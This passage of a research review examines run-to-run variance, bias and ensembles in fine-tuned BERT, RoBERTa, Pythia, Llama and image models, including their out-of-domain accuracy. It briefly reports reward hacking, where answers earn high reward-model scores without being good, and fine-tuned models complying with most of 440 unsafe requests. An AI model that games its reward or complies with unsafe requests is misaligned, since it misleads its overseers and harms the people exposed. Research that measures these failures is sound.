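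Longer training doesn't seem to bring the two groups together. When Juneja and colleagues followed the Quora models through fine-tuning, some poor copies near the boundary drifted toward the better cluster, while copies well inside either cluster became more firmly part of it. Neither basin is better in every respect, because the MNLI copies that avoid the word-overlap shortcut tend to rely on the shortcut based on complete phrases and clauses, though this at least requires recognizing some sentence structure.

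Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, examined where in the network the copies differ. They took the ten best and ten worst copies on HANS, joined the early layers of one copy to the later layers of another, and measured the combined model's accuracy on MNLI. Joining two copies in the early layers barely lowered accuracy. Joining them in roughly the last quarter of the network lowered it substantially if one copy was from the best group and the other from the worst, but hardly at all if both were from the same group. So the copies appear to share their general features and to differ in how the final layers use them.

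Both methods distinguish the two kinds of run using only MNLI text. A developer without examples from the target domain could therefore discover that their fine-tuned copies fall into two groups, but would not know which group will do better on that domain.

### Bias and variance in five sizes of BERT

Zhong and colleagues offer the most complete measurements of how variance changes with model size. Their smallest model, BERT-mini, has 4 layers and about 11 million parameters, and their largest has 24 layers and about 340 million. For MNLI text of the same kind as the training data, they split the error rate of the 50 copies at each size (five fine-tuned from each of ten pretraining runs) into three parts.

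| Model | Squared bias | Pretraining variance | Fine-tuning variance | Total variance | Variance as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini | 0.203 | 0.017 | 0.036 | 0.053 | 21% |
| Small | 0.179 | 0.017 | 0.036 | 0.053 | 23% |
| Medium | 0.157 | 0.014 | 0.040 | 0.054 | 26% |
| Base | 0.134 | 0.010 | 0.043 | 0.053 | 28% |
| Large | 0.111 | 0.007 | 0.043 | 0.050 | 31% |

Squared bias falls steadily with model size, as the classical theory predicts, but total variance does not rise. The error rate falls by 0.095 from the smallest model to the largest, and lower squared bias accounts for 0.092 of that. Variance makes up a growing share of the error only because the rest of the error shrinks.

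Total variance stays nearly constant as models grow, but pretraining variance falls by more than half while fine-tuning variance rises by about a fifth. The fall in pretraining variance fits the earlier finding by Vyas and colleagues that wider networks depend less on their initial weights. If "learning variance" means fine-tuning variance, it grows with size, but only by 0.007 over a thirtyfold increase in parameters.

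A model that is nearly always right can't vary much from run to run, so Zhong and colleagues also compared model sizes at equal levels of squared bias. Larger models still had lower pretraining variance on MNLI and usually higher fine-tuning variance. When the loss is the error rate, these two results are the same finding, because an example's squared bias determines its total variance, so lower pretraining variance means higher fine-tuning variance. But the researchers saw the same trend with a squared-error loss based on probabilities, where squared bias does not determine total variance.

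On SST-2 and the Quora questions, larger models again generally had higher fine-tuning variance. BERT-large had lower pretraining variance than BERT-base in every comparison, but the order of the other sizes depended on the task and the loss. Fine-tuning variance was 2 to 8 times as large as pretraining variance.

This last result seems to conflict with Yang and Park's finding that pretraining usually mattered much more than the order of the fine-tuning data. But Yang and Park measured accuracy on unfamiliar combinations of cities, while Zhong and colleagues measured individual predictions on familiar text. Differences between pretraining runs may be small in domain and larger out of domain. If so, the decline in pretraining variance shown in the table might not occur on unseen domains.

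### Examples on which the larger model is worse

In a comparison of single runs on MNLI, BERT-large was right and BERT-base wrong on about 7% of examples, and the reverse was true on about 4.5%. This doesn't show that the larger model is worse at any particular example, because two runs of BERT-base also differ on about 8% of examples. Zhong and colleagues therefore compared how often each size got each example right over many runs.

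The researchers first averaged out the randomness in fine-tuning for the smallest and largest models, leaving ten independent results per size. The largest model's accuracy was at least 40 percentage points lower than the smallest model's on 4.22% of examples. Chance produces some drops this large. To estimate how many, the researchers compared two mixed groups, each half small models and half large ones, and found such drops on 0.35% of examples. The difference between the two percentages is 3.87 points. They prove that, for a cutoff fixed in advance, this difference is on average no higher than the true share of examples where the larger model is worse. However, they chose the 40-point cutoff because it gave the largest difference, which by their estimate inflates the result by at most about a tenth. By the same method, BERT-large is worse than BERT-base on at least 1.2% of examples.

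One of the researchers checked the labels of examples that the smallest model almost always got right and the largest almost always got wrong, along with other MNLI examples, without knowing which group each came from. The researcher judged 66% of the labels correct in the first group and 86% in the second. Mislabeled examples therefore explain some of the reversals, but not all.

On these examples, the large model's error is mostly squared bias. Suppose the small model gets an example right in 95% of runs and the large one in 5%. Squared bias is then 0.0025 for the small model and 0.9025 for the large one, while variance is 0.0475 for both. Averaging many copies of the large model would reduce only the variance, so it would produce the wrong answer more consistently.

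### Separating real differences from test-set noise

The test scores of several copies will differ somewhat even if all the copies are equally good, because a test set is a limited sample. Jordan derives a formula that removes this noise. Let $V$ be the variance of the score between runs on a test of $n$ examples, and let $\varepsilon_i$ be the share of runs that get example $i$ wrong. An unbiased estimate of the variance in true accuracy, meaning accuracy on unlimited text from the same source, is

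$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac{n}{n-1}\left(V-\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)\right).$$

The subtracted term is the variance given earlier for independent errors. Any variance beyond that means errors tend to occur together, so some runs really are better than others.

On the HANS pattern with swapped subjects and objects, the fine-tuned copies had a mean accuracy of 19%, with a standard deviation of 17 points. Even if the pattern had only 100 sentence pairs, independent errors would produce a standard deviation of at most 3.9 points, so almost all of the variation comes from real differences between the copies.

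Jordan fine-tuned BERT-base and BERT-large 1,000 times each on MRPC, a small paraphrase task, and tested the resulting models on 1,725 examples of the same kind. The noise column below can be derived from the other two columns.

| Model | Standard deviation of test score | Due to test-set noise | Standard deviation of true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.80 points | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| BERT-large | 2.24 | 0.83 | 2.08 |

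Noise is about the same for BERT-base and BERT-large, but the variance in true accuracy is roughly 100 times greater for BERT-large. Selecting the best BERT-base runs is nearly pointless, because the 15% that did best on the validation set beat the average on the test set by only 0.09 points. With BERT-large, it makes sense to train several copies and keep the best.

This result is limited evidence that variance grows with model size, because it measures the variance of overall in-domain accuracy on a task with only 3,668 training examples. On MNLI, which has about a hundred times as many, Zhong and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.2 points for both models.

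*On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow, 2020) had already argued for a different explanation, that BERT-large's instability comes largely from problems in optimization. It recommends raising the learning rate gradually at the start, training for longer at a lower rate, and using Adam's bias correction, which matters in the first steps. Jordan's runs began at their highest learning rate and lasted only three passes over the data, so they lacked the first two remedies. Jordan's results for image networks also point to optimization, because doubling the learning rate from its best value increased the variance in true accuracy about fivefold.

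If Mosbach and colleagues are right, developers can make BERT-large much more stable without removing any parameters. Their remedies would probably help less with McCoy's copies, which all trained successfully and differed only in what they had learned. Testing on familiar text usually makes a failed training run easy to spot, but two successful runs that generalize differently may get the same score.

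### A change of domain in image networks

Jordan also measured the effect of changing domain, though only for images. The 1,000 networks in this experiment learned to classify ImageNet photographs, starting from random weights. Their true accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.034 points on ImageNet's validation set and 0.071 on a second set meant to match it. On three sets that differ from ImageNet in source or style, the standard deviation was between 0.179 and 0.257. It was highest for sketches, where the variance was about 57 times that on the validation set.

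These results support the idea that chance in training matters more on unseen domains, but the spread is only a quarter of a point, much smaller than the spread on HANS. Jordan notes that the pattern agrees with a theory by Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2024), who found that in logistic regression, initial weights matter more when inputs lie outside the range of the training data. They also found that pretraining reduces this dependence, so the same ratio may not hold for fine-tuned language models.

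Runs that did well on one new domain were not reliably better on another. For most pairs of image sets, accuracy on one explained less than 1% of the variation in accuracy on the other. The figure was highest, at 14%, for the two sets that both contain many sketches.

Jordan's experiments with smaller image networks also show that very little randomness is enough to produce variance. Multiplying one initial weight by 1.001 and changing nothing else led to networks that disagreed on 5.14% of test images after long training, compared with 5.19% for networks with entirely different random seeds. Changing only the initial weights produced as much variance in overall accuracy as changing the initial weights, the data order and the random alterations to the training images together. Fixing the seed makes a run repeatable, but the result is still one arbitrary draw from many. These findings also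 mean that one can't always measure how much each source of randomness contributes by varying them one at a time and adding up the effects.

### Repeated pretraining

*PolyPythias* contains ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each run starts from different weights and sees the training text in a different order. The researchers tested the models on multiple-choice questions without fine-tuning them, so all the variance comes from pretraining.

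Runs of the same size generally had similar overall accuracy but often gave different answers to individual questions. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement between runs peaked at about 0.7 after 1,000 training steps, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000, and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. If models choose each of four options equally often, a value of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer to 62.5% of questions. Much of this disagreement may come from questions that such small models can't answer reliably, and larger models that answer more questions correctly could disagree on fewer of them.

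Two of the 50 runs had unusual accuracy for their size. Both were 410-million-parameter models, the largest in the set, and they were the only runs whose loss suddenly spiked during training. As with BERT-large, the instability at the largest size looks like an optimization problem. Two runs are too few to show that instability becomes more common with size.

Other groups have also repeated pretraining. The MultiBERTs are 25 versions of BERT-base. Madaan and colleagues (2024) trained ten copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 210 billion tokens each, but did not release them. Most researchers cannot afford to repeat the pretraining of much larger models, so recent seed studies of larger models repeat only the fine-tuning.

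### Seed studies of larger models

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on 13 tasks with five seeds each and tested it on text similar to the training data. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.07 points on the Quora questions but 18.22 on one version of RTE, where mean accuracy was 69.6%. Two failed runs at about 47% and three normal ones at about 84.5% would produce these figures, and the model averaged 84.0% on the other version of RTE. If that is what happened, the high variance comes from runs that failed to train, and Mosbach and colleagues say developers can fix this kind of instability.

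Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, used LoRA to train a much larger model to reason in Greek, and repeated one configuration with three seeds. The model, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, has 36 billion parameters and uses about 4 billion of them for each token.

| Seed | Mean accuracy | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
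| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The gap of 7.7 points between runs was larger than every effect of data or training method that Kirouane and Petrocheilos had measured, and it led them to abandon five conclusions. The model always gave its most likely next token, so sampling did not contribute to the gap. The standard deviation is 4.4 points, but with only three runs this estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. They calculate that they would need about 11 seeds per method to detect even an effect of 6.3 points reliably.

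Answer format may explain part of the gap, since the weakest run also omitted the requested final line most often. Errors on the logic questions clustered, as they did on HANS. In one case, changing the seed reduced the share of true statements that the model labeled true from 84.7% to 17.3%, because it had started to answer "unknown" instead. Its results on the other two kinds of statement did not change. A small change in when a model gives a particular answer can therefore shift a whole group of predictions at once. Other behavior was stable. For example, all three copies reasoned in Greek.

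In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on general instructions, with five seeds for each dataset. They then gave the models 440 unsafe requests, a kind of text that the fine-tuning data lacked. In the most extreme case, copies of the Llama model complied with between 73% and 82% of the requests. Some of that range is sampling variance, because the models generated their answers with some randomness. The two models also come from different developers, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size.

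### Model size and unseen domains together

The experiments fall into the following pattern.

| Experiment | What the researchers repeated | Sizes | Tested on unseen domains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCoy and colleagues | Fine-tuning | One | Yes, HANS |
| Zhong and colleagues | Pretraining and fine-tuning | Five | Yes, but they split only in-domain error into bias and variance |
| Jordan, BERT | Fine-tuning | Two | No |
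| Jordan, ImageNet | All training | One | Yes, images |
| *PolyPythias* | Pretraining | Five | Not applicable without fine-tuning |
| Zhou and colleagues | Fine-tuning | One | No |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Fine-tuning | One | No |
| Fraser and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Two, from different developers | Yes, unsafe requests |

None of these studies reports how run-to-run variance on an unseen domain changes with model size, with other things equal. But Zhong and colleagues also ran their MNLI models on HANS and on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs from another source, and released the models and predictions. Anyone could use these to calculate squared bias, pretraining variance and fine-tuning variance on those sets for all five model sizes.

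Yang and Park also tested Pythia models of two sizes, each pretrained repeatedly, on unfamiliar questions. Accuracy ranged about twice as widely among the larger models, which suggests that variance can grow with size. However, the smaller models all scored low, which left them less room to differ, and the questions did not involve a new kind of text.

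## How much of the lost accuracy is variance and how much is bias

For image networks trained from scratch, Yang, Yu and colleagues divided the error on an unseen domain into squared bias and variance, and found that most of the extra error was bias. Comparable measurements on language models cover only familiar text, so the evidence for unseen domains is mostly indirect and comes from ensembles and other remedies.

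### A direct measurement on corrupted images

Yang, Yu and colleagues used CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They split its 50,000 training images at random into two halves and trained a ResNet34, an image network with 34 layers, on each half. Three such splits gave six networks of each width. Because the halves share no images, the measured variance includes variation caused by the choice of training sample.

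If two networks give the class probabilities $h_1(x)$ and $h_2(x)$ for an image, the unbiased estimate of variance is half the squared distance between them:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(x)=\tfrac12\lVert h_1(x)-h_2(x)\rVert^2.$$

The bias and variance estimates are averages over images and splits. Repeating the procedure on two separate portions of the data gave estimates that differed by only 0.6% for bias and 3% for variance.

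As model width increased from an eighth of the usual value to four times that value, squared bias fell steadily, while variance rose and then fell. Bias was the larger part of the error, so total error fell throughout.

A linear network with a random, fixed first layer has the same pattern. Suppose that the inputs have $d$ dimensions, that the network has $p\le d$ hidden units, and that training data is practically unlimited. The network can then learn only the part of the correct function that lies in a random $p$-dimensional subspace. With $\gamma=p/d$ and almost no regularization, Yang, Yu and colleagues' formulas reduce to

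$$\text{squared bias}=(1-\gamma)^2,\qquad \text{variance}=\gamma(1-\gamma),$$

measured relative to the size of the correct function. When there are very few hidden units, every run predicts roughly zero, so the runs agree. When there are $d$ units, every run can represent the whole function, so they agree again. Variance peaks halfway between, at $p=d/2$.

Yang, Yu and colleagues then tested their image networks on CIFAR10-C, which contains the CIFAR10 test photographs altered by 15 types of corruption, such as noise, blur and simulated weather. The labels stay the same, so this is a covariate shift. Both squared bias and variance rose, but bias accounted for most of the increase. The researchers plot both curves but give no percentages in their text.

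Adding layers increased variance on both clean and corrupted images, but it usually lowered bias by more. The deeper networks therefore did better on corrupted images, just as BERT-large did better than BERT-base on unseen product categories.

Blurring photographs is a narrow kind of shift, and it's unclear how far the result applies to new kinds of text. Language models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint also share that checkpoint's mistakes, so variance could be an even smaller part of their error than it is for these image networks.

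### Measurements on language models

In *Two-Stage Fine-Tuning for Improved Bias and Variance for Large Pretrained Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) split RoBERTa's error directly into bias and variance. They fine-tuned each model 25 times per task, using five resampled training sets and five seeds. The tasks below come from SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. In WiC, the model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and in MultiRC, it answers questions about a passage.

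| Task | Base: squared bias | Base: variance | Large: squared bias | Large: variance | Variance as a share of the large model's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.162 | 0.005 | 0.142 | 0.010 | 7% |
| RTE | 0.176 | 0.011 | 0.153 | 0.013 | 8% |
| WiC | 0.212 | 0.006 | 0.199 | 0.013 | 6% |
| MultiRC | 0.164 | 0.006 | 0.178 | 0.013 | 7% |

The larger model had more variance on every task, and about twice as much on three of the four. That fits the classical expectation better than Zhong and colleagues' finding that total variance barely changes with size. But variance made up at most 8% of the error.

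Zhong and colleagues found shares of 21% to 31% for BERT on MNLI. The loss function probably explains part of the gap. If one run gives the correct label a probability of 0.51 and another gives it 0.49, the two runs count as fully different under the error rate but almost identical under squared error on the probabilities.

Most of the variance came from the seeds and little from the training samples. The true effect of the samples may be even smaller, because averaging over only five seeds can leave up to a fifth of the seed variance in the estimate. On RTE, that fifth is 0.0022, about as much as the 0.0021 that Wang and colleagues attribute to sampling. The true effect could also be larger, because their five training sets were resampled from the same data and so differed less than fresh samples would.

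All of these tests used familiar kinds of text. On unfamiliar text, average accuracy alone is sometimes enough to show that bias is the larger part of the error. An error rate of $e$ includes at least $e^2$ of squared bias, so variance can make up at most $1-e$ of the error, which equals the average accuracy. McCoy's copies of BERT averaged 19% on sentences with subject and object swapped, so at least 81% of their error there was squared bias, even though accuracy varied widely between copies. But for a classifier that gets 70% of reviews right in a new product category, variance could be anything up to 70% of the error.

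If an error rate has a standard deviation of $s$ between runs, the average variance of single predictions is at least $s^2$. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports that the results of language models fine-tuned to recognize unsafe prompts varied more between seeds on unfamiliar collections of prompts than on familiar ones. Out of domain, the rate at which the models wrongly flagged harmless prompts had standard deviations of 8.8 to 19.6 percentage points, which implies an average prediction variance of at least 0.008 to 0.038 on those prompts. Fine-tuning variance can clearly matter on unseen text, but these figures don't show how much bias there was.

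### What an ensemble can and can't measure

Averaging independent runs reduces variance without changing squared bias, so an ensemble is a test of the claim that variance causes the lost accuracy. For $K$ runs with predictions $h_k$ and average $\bar h_K$, the following holds for any single text with label $y$:

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K(y-h_k)^2-(y-\bar h_K)^2=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K(h_k-\bar h_K)^2.$$

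An ensemble's squared error is lower than the average squared error of its members by the scatter of their predictions around the ensemble's prediction, which can be computed without labels. If the $K$ runs are independent and each has variance $V$, the expected improvement is $(1-1/K)V$, so ten runs remove 90% of the variance. If variance were the main reason for the extra error on a new domain, an ensemble of ten would remove most of it.

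Runs that share a checkpoint or a training set are not independent with respect to the chance events they share. If the predictions of two members have covariance $C$, the variance of the ensemble is

$$\frac VK+\frac{K-1}K\,C,$$

which never falls below $C$ however many members there are. With Zhong and colleagues' figures for BERT-base on MNLI, ten copies fine-tuned from one checkpoint would reduce a variance of 0.053 to 0.014. Of what remains, 0.010 is pretraining variance, which further copies from the same checkpoint can't remove. The improvement from an ensemble is therefore a lower limit on the variance of its members.

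Averaging the scores of several reward models doesn't help if they all reward the same flaw. Reward models are language models trained to score answers by how much people would like them. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compares ensembles of reward models that differ in pretraining with ensembles that differ only in fine-tuning, and finds that the ones that differ only in fine-tuning miss the uncertainty that comes from pretraining. Ensembles also failed to prevent several cases of reward hacking, where answers earn high scores without being good.

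Correlated errors are common even between models from different developers. *Hidden Clones* (2026) examines 17 models that answer questions about images and finds that, because their errors overlap, the models are equivalent to only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. The correlation between errors was 0.59 to 0.73 within a family of models and 0.46 to 0.58 between families. But these correlations are measured across questions, so they are high whenever the models fail on the same hard questions. Much of that overlap would count as bias in the decomposition used here, rather than as covariance between training runs.

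Another difficulty is that most studies report accuracy rather than squared error. An ensemble can't have a higher squared error than its average member, but it can have lower accuracy. For example, if each run has a 40% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, a majority vote of many independent runs will almost always be wrong.

*Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) reports results for five fine-tuned copies of a medical model that answers questions about chest X-rays. On familiar data, the copies were between 77.6% and 87.2% accurate, and their ensemble reached 85.7%. On X-rays from another source, the copies ranged from 52% to 92%, but the ensemble reached only 72.6%, less than the 78.7% of the model before fine-tuning. Chance in fine-tuning had a large effect on accuracy here, yet averaging the copies did not recover the lost accuracy.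 Someone with labeled examples from the new source could have chosen the best copy instead.

### Ensembles and averaged weights on unseen images

Running many models for every input is expensive, so some researchers average the models' weights instead, which produces a single model. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, divide the expected error of a model averaged from $M$ runs as follows:

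$$\mathbb E\left[\text{bias}^2+\frac1M\,\text{var}+\frac{M-1}M\,\text{cov}\right]+O(\bar\Delta^2).$$

The expression in brackets is the error of an ordinary ensemble. The last term, which Ramé and colleagues call locality, is needed because averaging the networks' weights only approximates averaging their predictions. $\bar\Delta^2$ is the expected squared distance between the average weights and the weights of the most distant member. Members should therefore make different predictions but have similar weights, two aims that partly conflict. Ramé and colleagues start every run from the same pretrained weights and vary the training settings moderately.

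They also link bias and variance to different kinds of shift. When the rule linking inputs to labels changes, runs that learned the old rule well will all make the same mistakes, which are bias. As they expected, averaging failed on colored digits when the link between color and label was reversed at test time. They argue that variance dominates when the inputs change, and support this with an analysis of very wide networks, in which training constrains predictions less for inputs that are less similar to the training data.

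However, their formula for bias also includes the average model's error on inputs that could never occur in the training domain, which can be large even if the rule stays the same. In the corrupted-image experiment, the inputs changed but the labels did not, and bias still rose more than variance. Variance therefore doesn't necessarily dominate when only the inputs change.

Results on unseen image domains also suggest that independent variance is usually a small part of the error. Each single model in the table was chosen from several for its highest validation accuracy on familiar data. Accuracies are averages over the test sets in each study.

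| Models | Single model | Ensemble | Averaged weights | Errors removed by the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, 72 runs | 47.8% | 50.8% | 51.5% | 6% |
| ViT-G, selected runs | 84.4% | 84.3% | 85.0% | None |
| ResNet-50, 20 runs | 64.6% | 67.1% | 66.8% | 7% |
| ResNet-50, 6 settings | 72.0% | 72.5% | 72.3% | 2% |
| ViT-L, 6 settings | 70.5% | 70.5% | 70.4% | None |

The CLIP and ViT-G results come from *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022), and the results for 20 runs of ResNet-50 come from Ramé and colleagues. The last two rows come from *Finetuning with Very-large Dropout* (Zhang and Bottou, 2024). An ensemble of 20 independent runs would remove 95% of their variance, so if variance were most of the error, we would expect the ensemble of 20 to remove far more than 7% of the mistakes.

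These percentages are only a rough guide to the share of variance, partly because the standard split into bias and variance is for squared error, not accuracy. They leave out some variance because the ensemble was compared with a well-chosen single model rather than an average one, and because all the runs started from the same pretrained checkpoint. But they may also count some gains that aren't from reducing run-to-run variance, since the runs differed in settings such as the learning rate as well as by chance.

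Models with similar accuracy on familiar images can differ much more on unfamiliar ones. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, an image model pretrained on captioned pictures, to classify ImageNet photographs. The two best runs were 80.4% and 79.9% accurate on ImageNet but 47.8% and 43.9% accurate on images from other sources. Averaging the weights of all 72 runs (a "uniform soup") raised accuracy on those other images to 51.5% but slightly lowered it on ImageNet.

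Averaging weights did slightly better out of domain than averaging predictions for both CLIP and ViT-G. For ViT-G, averaging predictions didn't help, so the 0.6-point gain from averaging weights is unlikely to have come from canceling random differences between predictions. Averaging weights may help because it keeps the model closer to the pretrained one. If several runs move the weights equally far in perpendicular directions, the average of $k$ runs is only $1/\sqrt k$ as far from the pretrained weights as each run. Smaller changes might reduce bias by preserving useful pretrained features, as in Kumar and colleagues' account of feature distortion. Wortsman and colleagues found larger gains for pairs of runs whose changes were closer to perpendicular, although greater diversity between the runs could also explain that.

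### Ensembles of language models

Averaging weights has helped language models less. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained language models BERT and T5 32 times each on four familiar text tasks. Averaging the weights of selected runs improved BERT by 0 to 0.7 points over the best single run. Juneja and colleagues found that copies of BERT can lie in separate basins. This may be one obstacle, because averaging weights across the barrier between basins may produce a worse model than either copy.

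*Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) tests the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on unseen domains. After fine-tuning on OBQA, a set of elementary science questions, a single model scored 77.7% on that set and an average of 52.4% on six others, including questions on law, health and computer science. An ensemble of checkpoints saved during one training run scored 78.2% and 51.8%. This is a weak test of the variance explanation because the checkpoints share nearly all the randomness of that run, so their covariance is high.

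*C-LoRA* (2025) reports that ensembles of separately fine-tuned language models generally kept higher accuracy on shifted question sets than the method it proposes. This comparison doesn't show how much of the ensembles' accuracy came from averaging, because that requires comparing each ensemble with its own members.

Building an ensemble from very different models helps only a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares diverse ensembles of language models with less diverse ones of similar ability. With majority voting, the diverse ensembles gave 0.2 to 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions on each of the ten benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, they gave 2.6 more correct answers per 100. The ensembles combined different models rather than repeated runs of one model, so these gains can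 come from differences in the models' biases as well as from variance.

Wang and colleagues also built ensembles of RoBERTa-large, and their earlier measurements help show whether variance could explain the gains. The next table compares the share of squared error due to variance with the share of the gap between the single model's F1 and 100 that the ensemble closed. COPA is a small task about cause and effect, and CB is a small task about entailment.

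| Task | Variance share of squared error | Single model, F1 | Ensemble of five, F1 | Shortfall recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 7% | 84.3 | 84.7 | 3% |
| WiC | 6% | 70.3 | 71.0 | 2% |
| RTE | 8% | 83.5 | 85.5 | 12% |
| MultiRC | 7% | 74.7 | 82.2 | 30% |
| COPA | 2% | 81.2 | 93.6 | 66% |
| CB | 1% | 62.1 | 92.7 | 81% |

The gains on BoolQ and WiC are about as large as a modest reduction in variance would produce. The gains on MultiRC, COPA and CB look much too large for that. F1 and squared error are different scales, so a small change in squared error can produce a large change in F1 if many predictions lie close to the cutoff between two labels. But the single models' average scores on these three tasks had 95% confidence intervals of about ±12 to ±19 points, which suggests that some runs failed to train. The ensemble method saves several versions of a model, selects among them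 and takes a majority vote, so much of its benefit may come from discarding or outvoting failed runs.

Wang and colleagues argue that ensembling reduces the variance due to optimization, but they did not measure the variance of the finished ensembles. They also tested on text from the same domain as the training data. Their results show that repeated training can be very useful on small datasets, where training often fails, but they do not show that variance causes the loss of accuracy on new domains.

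### Lower variance or richer features

Some researchers argue that ensembles also help on unseen domains because several models together use more features than one. This is compatible with the variance explanation only in some cases. Suppose ten features each equal 1 for every favorable review in the training data, and the correct output is 1. In a new domain, five of the features are missing and equal 0.

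| What the runs rely on | Average prediction | Squared bias | Variance | Error of one run | Error of a large ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature, chosen by chance in each run | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| The same feature in every run, now missing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All ten features equally | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If each run learns one of the ten features by chance, using all ten features removes variance, and an ensemble does just as well. If every run learns the same feature, perhaps because it is the easiest to learn, using all ten reduces bias, and an ensemble does not help. A remedy that helps much more than an ensemble is therefore probably reducing bias.

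As a remedy, Zhang and Bottou fine-tune with very large dropout. At each training step, they set a random 90% of the features entering the last layer to zero and multiply the rest by ten. In a linear model with squared error, this adds an average penalty of $9\sum_i w_i^2\phi_i^2$, where $\phi_i$ is the value of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. In the example above, the penalty is 9 if the model relies entirely on one feature, but 0.9 if it gives each of the ten a weight of 0.1. Dropout therefore favors spreading the weight over many features, even if one would be enough for the training data.

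Zhang and Bottou used four image collections, each with four domains, and trained models on three domains and tested them on the fourth. Dropout raised ResNet-50's average accuracy on unseen domains from 72.0% to 74.0%. Combining the predictions of models trained with six different settings gave only 72.5%, and combining checkpoints from a single run gave 72.9%. For ViT-L, a larger image model, dropout added 0.9 points, while combining predictions across the six settings added nothing.

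If an ensemble of six independent runs removes five sixths of the variance and gains 0.5 points, removing all of it should gain roughly 0.6. Dropout gained 2.0 points, so most of its benefit probably came from lower bias. This estimate is rough, because gains in accuracy needn't be proportional to reductions in variance, and the ensemble included settings that were worse than the one chosen for the single model. Comparing the predictions of repeated runs with and without dropout would be a direct test, but Zhang and Bottou do not report this comparison. An ensemble of models trained with dropout reached 74.6%, so dropout apparently left some variance.

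The benefit of dropout also depended on the quality of pretraining. Dropout added only 0.6 points to a ResNet-50 pretrained on less varied alterations of the same images, and the best dropout rate was about zero for a network trained from scratch. This supports Zhang and Bottou's view that fine-tuning mostly selects among features learned in pretraining, and that dropout makes it select more of them. The results also weaken the case for pruning to reduce excess capacity, because dropout helped on unseen domains without permanently removing parameters.

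Averaging a pretrained model with its own fine-tuned version affects bias as well as variance. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023) finds images that pretrained and fine-tuned CLIP models both misclassify but their average classifies correctly. For example, suppose one model gives scores of 2, 3 and 0 to the correct class and two wrong ones, while the other gives 2, 0 and 3. Each picks a different wrong class, but the average scores are 2, 1.5 and 1.5, so the average picks the right one. The two models rely on different features because one had extra training, not by chance, so averaging them changes the expected prediction and can reduce bias.

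*Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) applies the same idea to Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters. In its theory and simulations, combining pretrained and fine-tuned weights gives a better balance between the old task and the new one. The combined model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, had a standard deviation of 0.06 over five seeds. This is small compared with the differences between methods, so variation between seeds is unlikely to explain the gains.

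*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) also discusses averaged weights in terms of bias and variance. It uses "variance" to mean how much one model's error rate differs between test questions. Longer fine-tuning on mathematics problems increased this variance, because the model came to answer each question either almost always correctly or almost always incorrectly. Like the variance in Duchi and Namkoong's work, this is not run-to-run variance.

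## Whether larger models lose more accuracy on unseen domains

Surplus parameters can be a general cause of out-of-domain failure only if the loss of accuracy recurs across domains, grows with model size, and remains after controlling for in-domain accuracy. This control is necessary because a more accurate model has more accuracy to lose. For example, a classifier that guesses between two equally common labels is right half the time on any domain, so its accuracy does not fall when the domain changes.

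Most of the relevant studies compare overall accuracy using one or a few runs per model. They test whether larger models do worse on unseen domains, as the variance explanation suggests, but they do not measure how much individual predictions vary between runs. A larger drop in accuracy could also come from bias.

### Accuracy and the gap

The gap between a model's in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy can widen even while its out-of-domain accuracy improves. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, fine-tuned two sizes of BERT on SST-2, which contains short remarks by film critics, and tested them on IMDb, which contains full-length reviews by ordinary viewers. BERT-base scored 91.9% on SST-2 and 87.5% on IMDb, while BERT-large scored 93.6% and 88.3%. The larger model is still the better choice for classifying IMDb reviews,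 by 0.8 points, although its gap is 5.3 points instead of 4.4.

Suppose that a group of models lies on a straight line, $A_{\text{out}}=a+bA_{\text{in}}$. The gap is then

$$A_{\text{in}}-A_{\text{out}}=(1-b)A_{\text{in}}-a.$$

If $b$ is below 1, every gain in in-domain accuracy widens the gap, whether it comes from more parameters, more data or longer training. Model size has an additional harmful effect only if larger models fall below the line, doing worse on the new domain than smaller models with the same in-domain accuracy.

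### Two sizes of BERT in 2020

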